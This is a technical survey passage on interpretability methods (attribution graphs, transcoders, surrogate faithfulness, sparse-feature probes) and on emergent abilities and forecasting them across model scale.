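### Reading an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the likely next tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

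$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's strength and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes between the two, including routes through the fixed attention patterns. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the threshold.

To find the most important nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of all the edges and scale those entering each node to sum to 1. If $\bar{A}$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence along paths of every length is

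$$B = \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \bar{A})^{-1} - I$$

Keeping only the most influential nodes typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. A person then groups similar features.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, has some paths that estimate the size of the sum and another that computes its last digit. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the paths produce 95. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the model handles size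 and last digit separately than that the last-digit path does exact arithmetic.

Some of these confirmations are easy to get because the experiments keep attention fixed. If the graph has a direct edge between two features, changing the first will then almost certainly change the second. Checking for effects two or more steps away is more informative. Ameisen and colleagues also usually changed several features at once, tried different ranges of layers, and reported the range with the largest effect.

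### How well the replacement fits

Ameisen and colleagues' main figures measure different things:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Most likely next token, replacement model against original | Same on 50% of selected prompts (18-layer model) |
| Transcoder's MLP outputs against the real ones, averaged over layers | Normalised error of about 11.5% (18-layer model) and 21.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
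| Influence of one feature on another in the graph against the effect of ablating the first in the original | Rank correlation of 0.72 |
| Direction of the change one layer after matching perturbations, local replacement model against original | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 (18-layer model) |

The first two figures measure fidelity. The 50% comes from a transcoder with 10 million features. The Haiku transcoder had nearly twice the error despite having up to 30 million features, so the larger dictionary didn't compensate for the model being more capable.

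The other two bear on mechanistic faithfulness. The 0.72 is an average over 20 prompts and shows that the graph is fairly good at ranking which features affect which others. It measures only the size of the effects, not their sign, and some of it may come from direct edges that were almost certain to be confirmed. In the broader perturbation test, agreement over one layer ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of change. Over further layers, errors in the size of the effects grew faster than errors in their direction, possibly because the local model keeps the rescaling factors fixed. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better and matched more next tokens, but their perturbation effects agreed slightly less well with the original model's, so fidelity can evidently improve while mechanistic faithfulness declines.

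Later figures are hard to compare with these. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports 59% token accuracy for a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. However, its prompts came from its own memory tasks, where the next token may be much easier to predict than in varied text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still gives a figure of about 50% for full replacement. In image models, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that performance stayed close to the original's when transcoders replaced only the late layers, but was worse when they replaced every layer at every position.

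Researchers also score the graphs themselves with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports an average of 0.617 over 100 prompts for its best design, so 38% of the influence still comes from error nodes. The second-best design had the worst reconstruction error but used more active features per token, which gave influence more routes around the error nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) accordingly treats this score as a measure of reconstruction and judges replacement by the output of the whole substituted model.

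*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also questions whether transcoders were needed, and its subtitle claims that many of their features are "neurons in disguise". Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders clearly beat neurons, but their neuron baseline set weakly active neurons to zero. The newer paper also keeps only the most active neurons, but adds a learned linear correction for what the others would have contributed. This is a fairer comparison. To the extent that the claim holds, superposition is a weaker reason to give up on neurons than it seemed.

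### A check against a known circuit

Goodfire tested its transcoder on a task that other researchers had already explained, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Those researchers had found MLP neurons that promote years after the starting one and suppress years before it.

The transcoder recovered features that promote later years, without the hand-designed experiments of the original study. But the features were less tidy than the neurons. One leading feature promoted high numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would support 62 even after 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11, and a third favoured low numbers. Goodfire selected the features using a single prompt and measured only their direct effect on the output, and either choice could have made the circuit look messier than it is.

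Ameisen and colleagues found similarly narrow features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the dictionary grew. A mechanism that is general in the original model can therefore look like a collection of special cases in the replacement model.

### Why the model looked at "Sally"

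Attribution graphs built with fixed attention patterns don't explain why the model attended to a particular word. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not why it attended to that word. The key step in an induction head is determining where to attend, so the graph leaves out the mechanism. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter B and doesn't show how the model picked out 1945.

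Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. Before attention scores become weights, a head's score for attending from one position to another is a product of the two residual-stream vectors, $x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\,x_k$. If an autoencoder writes each vector as a sum of features, the score splits into pairs:

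$$\sum_i \sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\big(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,v_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are feature strengths at the two positions and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions. A researcher can list the pairs that raised the score most.

For "Aunt Sally", the list shows two stages. Some heads first carry information from "Aunt" to the next word, which gives "Sally" a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues prevented those heads from matching on the aunt-or-uncle feature, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, but on fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention fixed. This suggests that other heads were compensating, as in the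 self-repair experiments.

The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. When Haiku was asked whether a banana was a particular colour, one group of attention heads attended to "banana" if the colour was right, and another group if it was wrong. Haiku didn't seem to retrieve the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

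This extension gives up the linear edges that transcoders provide. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two transcoder features, so Kamath and colleagues used autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and traced only between neighbouring layers. These edges pass through the model's real MLPs, which are nonlinear, so the edges may hold only very close to the prompt being studied. An alternative on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the multitoken transcoder, replaces the attention layer with features that each use their own blend of the original heads' attention patterns. Kamath and colleagues found that its errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graph.

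A head may also attend to one word because the others scored badly, and the method cannot automatically identify the pairs that lowered those scores. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the space in which a head compares two positions into a few low-dimensional parts that people can interpret. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model itself, training GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. The sparse version needed about one-sixteenth as many pairs of positions as the original to account for 90% of an edge.

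### Inactive features and error nodes

Attribution graphs include only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because those features are suppressed, but they don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing such prompts with ones about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This method works when a researcher has a suitable contrast. Otherwise, they would have to search through tens of millions of inactive features.

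Error nodes leave a more basic gap because they feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a path traced back to one stops there. On familiar prompts, researchers can often find an interesting path that avoids them. Ameisen and colleagues studied a request for malware, written with scrambled capitalization and misspellings, which Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph showed refusal features active at the start of the reply, but the researchers could not trace what in the request had activated them.

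## Why a surrogate that fits can still be wrong

An error node at least shows where the surrogate falls short, but other failures give no such sign. A surrogate may match the network's answers on every familiar input and then differ on new ones, or it may keep matching them but reach them by different steps.

### A small number that decides the answer

Suppose a network's last layer holds two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the network answers "yes" if $h_2$ is positive and "no" otherwise. On familiar inputs, $h_1$ varies with a standard deviation of 1, and $h_2$ is always a tenth of $h_1$. All the activations therefore lie on one line. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, needs only the direction (1, 0.1) to capture 100% of the variance. It replaces each pair with

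$$\hat{h} = \frac{h_1 + 0.1\,h_2}{1.01}\,(1,\ 0.1)$$

A surrogate that reads its answer from $\hat{h}$ agrees with the network every time.

Now suppose that on new inputs $h_2$ still has a standard deviation of 0.1 but no longer depends on $h_1$. For the pair (1, −0.1), the network answers "no", but the reconstruction is about (0.98, 0.098), so the surrogate answers "yes". The surrogate's answer depends on the sign of $h_1 + 0.1\,h_2$, which is nearly always the sign of $h_1$. If both numbers follow bell curves, the reconstruction still captures 98% of the variance, but the surrogate agrees with the network only 50.3% of the time.

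Refitting on the new inputs would not help. Principal component analysis keeps the direction of greatest variance, which would then be $h_1$ alone, with 99% of the variance. The reconstruction would set $h_2$ to 0, even though the network's answer depends on it.

### Bracket languages and computer code

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that trained transformers can fail in the same way. They trained two-layer models on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The trained models seemed to do this in two steps: the first attention layer computed each position's nesting depth, and the second used that depth to find the matching bracket.

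In the researchers' tests, the models were perfect on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training with different bracket types. They were nearly perfect on strings with new patterns and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting.

To build a surrogate, Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's keys and queries, the vectors that an attention head compares to decide where to attend. They collected these vectors from 1,000 training strings and kept only their main directions. With as few as four dimensions, the surrogate made nearly the same predictions as the original on patterns seen in training. On new patterns the original was still almost always right, but the surrogate's predictions differed considerably. Replacing each vector with the centre of its nearest cluster produced a similar gap, so judging the original by either surrogate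 would have underestimated how well it handles new patterns.

The likely reason is similar to the one in the two-number example. The vectors strongly encode whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and encode finer differences in depth more weakly. The coarse information is often enough for familiar strings. An eight-dimensional surrogate even reproduced many of the original's mistakes at shallow depths, where both tended to attend to brackets two levels too high or too low. But at depths 11 and 12, it failed in cases where the original succeeded.

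A different simplification made the opposite error. Friedman and colleagues put all of the second layer's attention on the highest-scoring position. This surrogate matched the original on seen and new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the highest score and still answered wrongly, because too much of its attention went to other brackets. This simplification involved no fitting to data, so a poor choice of fitting data can't explain the surrogate's failure.

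They also trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions, then tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. This time they simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages, though it didn't drop noticeably on more deeply nested Java. The gap between Java and the other languages was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords, which a model can often predict from nearby text.

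One head, apparently an induction head, stood out. When the researchers cut its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16, the surrogate agreed with the original on 75% of characters in repeated names in Java, and on as few as 61% in an unseen language. A careful researcher would have noticed the problem from the poor Java score alone, whereas the bracket models showed almost no sign of a problem on familiar data.

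Friedman and colleagues think that fitting surrogates to more varied data would close some of these gaps, but not those caused by features that matter to the network but vary little. Their models were small, and they simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger errors, and they left tests on large language models to later work.

### Sparse features on unfamiliar text

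In later tests on models with billions of parameters, researchers trained one probe on a few sparse autoencoder features and another on the model's raw activations, then compared the two on unfamiliar data. If the features match concepts the model uses, a probe built from a few of them should be less likely to pick up coincidental patterns in the training data.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran this comparison on Gemma 2 9B. They used 113 classification tasks, eight of which had test sets that differed from the training data. For example, they translated prompts into another language or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The ordinary probes generally did better than the sparse ones on these test sets.

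One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature, which an automated method had labelled as mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The feature did not respond to the French phrase. Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether the sparse probes had relied on irrelevant features. Removing features that a language model judged irrelevant raised the score on unfamiliar data by 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on another, much less than the scores had dropped.

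A feature that responds only to English may still describe the model accurately, because the model may well have a separate representation of the English phrase. The mistake is in the label, which covers more than the feature does. People who read the label would expect the feature to respond to French too.

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team describe a similar test on a safety problem. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, some disguised by jailbreaks, and tested them on other datasets with new jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe scored about 0.999 on these datasets. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features together fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the other datasets.

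The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. This is closer to what Friedman and colleagues did, because it tests what the simplified activations lose. The table gives the drop in score compared with a probe on the original activations.

| Autoencoder | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
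| Trained further on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss was tiny on familiar kinds of prompt and 16 to 27 times as large on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who checked only the familiar kinds would have concluded that the reconstruction kept nearly everything relevant to harmful intent.

Partly because of these results, Smith and colleagues gave autoencoder research a lower priority, but they were unsure how much they could conclude from their test. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder could fail. The comparison also slightly favoured the linear probes, because the team had used autoencoder features to find and remove flaws in the training data before training either kind of probe. For example, only the harmless prompts had contained questions.

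Linear probes don't always carry over to new data either. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) compared linear probes with single sparse autoencoder features for detecting, inside Gemma 2, whether a question was answerable. On the type of question used for training, linear probes were about 90% accurate and the best features about 80%. On other types, the accuracy of both varied widely. The linear probe did badly on questions about celebrities, where a few of the features did considerably better. The autoencoder contained good features for several of the unfamiliar datasets, but a researcher who chose the features that scored best on the training data would have missed them.

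In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem is how autoencoders learn their dictionaries, not the idea of sparse features. They built artificial activations by mixing known concepts, then tested autoencoders and linear probes on combinations that had not occurred in training. Both methods struggled with the new combinations. For instance, if concept 1 had appeared only alongside concept 2 in training, a probe could learn to detect it partly through signs of concept 2, and would then fail when concept 1 appeared with concept 3.

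They then replaced the autoencoder's encoder with an algorithm that runs a separate search for the few concepts that could have produced each activation. When they gave this algorithm the true concept directions, its codes gave about 97% accuracy on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. With the directions that an autoencoder had learned, it did barely better than the autoencoder's encoder, so the learned directions must have been wrong. An older method of learning directions reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it also failed with thousands of concepts.

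This is good evidence that the failures aren't inherent to sparse features, but it comes only from artificial data. The older method also beat autoencoders on activations from Gemma 2 2B, by 1.2 percentage points on average, but the test texts there resembled the training texts. The artificial results are also hard to reconcile with the DeepMind test, where linear probes were near-perfect. Perhaps the new jailbreaks in that test didn't separate concepts that had always appeared together.

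*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports the opposite for vision models, with autoencoder features generalising better than the original embeddings. Autoencoders may also help detect unfamiliar inputs. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used them to pick out small prompt changes that lowered language models' benchmark scores.

A model's internals on familiar inputs can sometimes predict its behaviour on new ones. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify bracket strings. All of them classified familiar strings perfectly but followed different rules on unfamiliar ones, and their internal representations of familiar strings predicted which rule each would follow. These predictions were sometimes right even when a model's implementation of the rule did not rely on the structure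 that predicted it, so a successful prediction doesn't prove that the mechanism has been found. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) found that features with a known causal role were the most reliable predictors of whether a language model's answers would be correct on unfamiliar data.

### A transcoder that skips a step

A surrogate can also be right on every input and wrong about how the network gets there. The example in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* is a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1. Its first layer has four neurons:

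$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise, so the network takes two steps, and the second uses only the results of the first.

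The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity, none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features produced all the outputs by acting as a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and produced the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four responded to inputs for which one of the XORs is false. A graph of this transcoder would show the answer coming straight from the inputs, with no second step.

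An intervention exposes the error. For the input $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=1$, $d=-1$, the network has $e=g=1$ and $i=1$. If a researcher sets $e$ to 0 between the layers, the network's $i$ falls to 0. The transcoder still gives 1 as long as its second-layer features stay inactive, because it has already computed the answer from the inputs. A transcoder trained separately for each layer did recover both steps. It could not take this shortcut because its first-layer features can't write to the second layer's output.

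The shortcut arises because it lowers the training penalty, and nothing in the objective rewards keeping the network's intermediate steps. The first-layer features have to be active anyway to reproduce the first layer's output. If they also write the second layer's output, no second-layer feature has to be active. The penalty depends on the size of a feature's decoder, but it treats the decoders for all layers as one long vector. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a decoder of length $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$, whereas four separate features, each writing to one layer, would have lengths adding up to 4.

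One reader informally tested the decoder part of this explanation on transcoders for Qwen 3, and reported that adding up the decoder lengths separately for each layer made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. If that holds up, the reduction in active features probably matters more than the lower penalty on decoders.

Other readers questioned whether the shortcut matters. A single layer of features is enough to compute this Boolean function, and one reader cared about a wrong circuit only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers replied that matching outputs, even on new inputs, don't show that the steps match, and the steps matter to anyone who wants to know how the model works. They also matter to anyone who wants to monitor or change the intermediate result, because the transcoder's circuit wrongly implies that this result plays no part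 in the answer.

If the inputs can take values other than +1 and −1, the shortcut must also give wrong outputs for some inputs to this network. The output of a single layer of features can bend only along flat surfaces that run through the whole input space. The network's output bends at $a-b=1$ only where $c$ and $d$ differ by more than 2, so no finite set of first-layer features can match that output everywhere.

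### A transcoder that memorises

Unfaithful features can form even within a single layer. Olah, who works at Anthropic, showed this with a network that takes the absolute value of each input:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned almost exactly these two features for each input. Olah then made one particular input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra feature that recognised $p$ and produced the whole output for it:

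$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. The network treats $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the network had not. The reason is again sparsity, since one active feature now does the work of three. More repetition and a stronger sparsity penalty both made such features more likely.

The transcoder's output can be exactly right at $p$ but wrong nearby. Suppose $\lambda = 1$, $b = 2$, and only the memorised feature is active. At $p$ the feature's strength is $3 - 2 = 1$, so the transcoder's first three outputs are (1, 1, 1), the same as the network's. If the first input drops to 0.9, the network's outputs become (0.9, 1, 1). The feature's strength drops to $2.9 - 2 = 0.9$, so the transcoder's outputs become (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Each of these outputs depends on all three inputs in the transcoder, but on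 only one in the network.

Olah calls the work preliminary and asks readers to hold its claims with low confidence. He also notes that real models probably do memorise some of their training data, in which case a transcoder feature for a memorised example would be correct. Finding such a feature doesn't show whether the model memorised the example or only the transcoder did.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

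The evidence that cross-layer transcoders skip steps in real language models is indirect, because nobody knows the models' true circuits. The researchers behind the Boolean example trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer version had similar numbers across layers. This would happen if the cross-layer transcoder used early features to reproduce what the model computes in later layers. It would also happen if the model itself computed many features early and carried them forward, which is the case cross-layer transcoders were designed for.

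They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contribution to the most likely next token came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution built up steadily through the model. But the two types of transcoder came from different research groups, so differences in training may explain some of the contrast.

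The two kinds of transcoder can lead to different conclusions about the same prompt. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. The cross-layer graph connects the answer mostly to features in the first two layers for particular words, which suggests that the model memorised the text. The per-layer graph also includes features for lists of present-tense verbs, which combine with features that promote forms of "sell". This suggests that the model applies general grammar, with some memorisation.

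The researchers tested the verb features on other text. The features responded at the expected place in 11 of 20 prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 prompts without them. When they suppressed these features, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". Suppressing the features also shifted the predictions towards "-ing" forms in a licence the researchers had made up.

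These results support the per-layer account but don't establish it. Pushing activations along a direction can change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction, as the dispute over subspace illusions showed. The model may have memorised the licence, and the per-layer transcoder may have added a step that the model doesn't perform. But the licence probably also appeared many times in the transcoders' training data, so the cross-layer transcoder could have memorised it instead, as in Olah's example. A more direct test would be to stop later layers in the original model from reading the intermediate result. The model should then fail to predict "sell" if it needs that result, but still predict it if the layers are only repeating the same information.

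## Capabilities that appear as models grow

Researchers also study small models to learn what a larger model will be able to do and how, often before anyone has trained the larger one. Abilities that appear only at large scale make both questions hard to answer, because a small model that fails at a task contains no working mechanism for the task that researchers could study.

### Jumps in performance

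Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, introduced the use of "emergent" for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the version with 13 billion parameters did clearly better. In Google's LaMDA family, the jump came at 68 billion parameters.

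In another test, models must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the problem. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing without the changes GPT-3's developers had suggested.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the definition of emergence depends on which smaller models people happen to have tested. If developers had only trained models large enough to do arithmetic, nobody would have seen a model fail at it, and arithmetic would not count as emergent.

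### How a metric can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and an answer counts as correct only if all $L$ of its tokens are right. If the errors are independent,

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L$$

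For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

When per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the score rises from 11% to 60%. A model in the first row would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, so it would seem unable to do the task.

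Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same outputs by counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. Even the smallest model scored above chance when they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions. They acknowledge that errors on different tokens aren't independent, but accuracy fell roughly as the formula predicts when answers got longer.

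Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the jumps that earlier researchers had marked there appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple choice. This does not mean that 92% of the jumps would disappear under another metric. Schaeffer and colleagues could check that only for LaMDA, because its outputs were public. LaMDA's multiple-choice jumps did disappear when they switched to the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities.

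Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models already assigned more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they noted that a lack of partial credit can't fully explain jumps on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

The dispute matters for interpretability because a jump caused by the metric doesn't require a new mechanism. The large model may be doing the same computation as the small one with fewer errors, in which case an explanation of the small model could still apply to the large one. The jump still matters to anyone who needs a correct sum, because a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

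### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared each model's scores with its pre-training loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. On eight of twelve tasks, scores improved smoothly as the loss fell. The other four were exam questions and maths word problems, each in English and Chinese. On these, models performed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all followed the same curve, so size seemed to matter only because larger models reach a lower loss.

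This explains how a smooth law for the loss can produce a threshold in size. If an ability appears at loss $\eta$, and the loss of a model with $N$ parameters is $L_\infty + (N_0/N)^\alpha$, the ability appears at

$$N^* = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

Nothing unusual happens to the loss at $N^*$, so a researcher who monitored only the loss would not notice that the model had gained an ability.

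For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that models gave to the right option, which involves no all-or-nothing cutoff. This probability stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but it can improve without any progress on the task. With four options, a model that always gives each option 25% has a Brier score of 0.75. A model that puts 70% on an option picked at random and 10% on each of the others averages 1.02, which is worse. Neither model's probabilities contain any information about which option is right. A smooth Brier curve is therefore weak evidence that the smaller models were getting better at the task.

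The value of 2.2 depends on the training text and on how the model splits text into tokens, so it doesn't carry over to other model families.

### Luck in training

Most scaling curves show one training run at each model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, instead trained 200 small transformers at each size, changing only the random seed. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that did well on the longer sums and another that did badly.

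As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. Training only one model per size could show a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds. Runs still split into successes and failures under a continuous metric, the largest loss on any token of the answer. Models with a single layer always failed on the longer sums, however wide they were. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

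These results complicate the metric objection. The average over many runs rose fairly smoothly, but individual runs mostly either succeeded or failed, so a smooth average does not show that any one model acquired the ability gradually.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a language model. They took Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random weights, and retrained it on news mixed with exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of runs scored near 0% because those models had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The other group scored at or above chance level, which is 25%. With 1.5 billion parameters, every run scored around chance level or better. Much of this jump therefore came from learning the multiple-choice format, so it is weak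 evidence of how much the models knew.

The overall training loss of the 80 runs formed a single cluster, so the split was not visible in it. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Du and colleagues' claim that models with the same loss have the same abilities. But the Qwen models were small and had lost part of their original training, so it's unclear how often ordinary large models vary this much.

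### Forecasting abilities from smaller runs

Developers can forecast a large model's pre-training loss fairly well from smaller models, but forecasts of particular abilities are much less reliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved predictably on 18 of them. On the other 28, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or was too noisy to extrapolate.

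All 46 tasks come from one study, so 39% is not a general success rate. Small changes in the set-up can also change the result. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, showed an irregular trend in that study but a clean one in another study that used more answer choices and differed in other details. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which training data seemed better for a task.

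Badly tuned small models may account for some failed forecasts. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a law for pre-training loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. The law was accurate when they tried 256 combinations of training settings (such as the learning rate) at each size, but they could not fit a reliable one with only 16. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A researcher who tunes a small model carelessly could therefore mistake a bad training run for a limit on what models of that size can do.

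This is encouraging for forecasts of loss, although small errors still compound when researchers extrapolate. To infer abilities from loss, the study assumes that models with the same loss on the same training data have the same abilities. Zhao and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether this is always true.

### Fine-tuning a small model to see what is coming

A loss threshold is of little use for forecasting if researchers learn its value only after a model has crossed it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to estimate it earlier. When they trained weak models further on examples of a task, the ability appeared at a higher loss than it otherwise would, and more examples moved the threshold further. They described this with

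$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where $E(D)$ is the loss at which the ability appears after training on $D$ examples, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are fitted numbers. To forecast what happens without this extra training, they set $D$ to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

They fitted the formula to intermediate versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and compared its forecasts with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out the stronger 3-billion versions to see how early the forecast would have worked. It needed about a quarter of the compute required to reach the threshold on exam questions and maths word problems, and about half on CommonsenseQA and a grammar test.

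This method gives little warning. PaLM used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, so a developer with a model like GPT-3 could not have used it to predict PaLM's success on the word-meaning test. For abilities that are already above chance, Snell and colleagues cite an OpenAI forecast that covered a thousandfold increase in compute. Snell and colleagues also predicted that a model in Meta's Llama 2 series would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems at around 325 billion parameters, but their largest model had 70 billion, so they could not test this.

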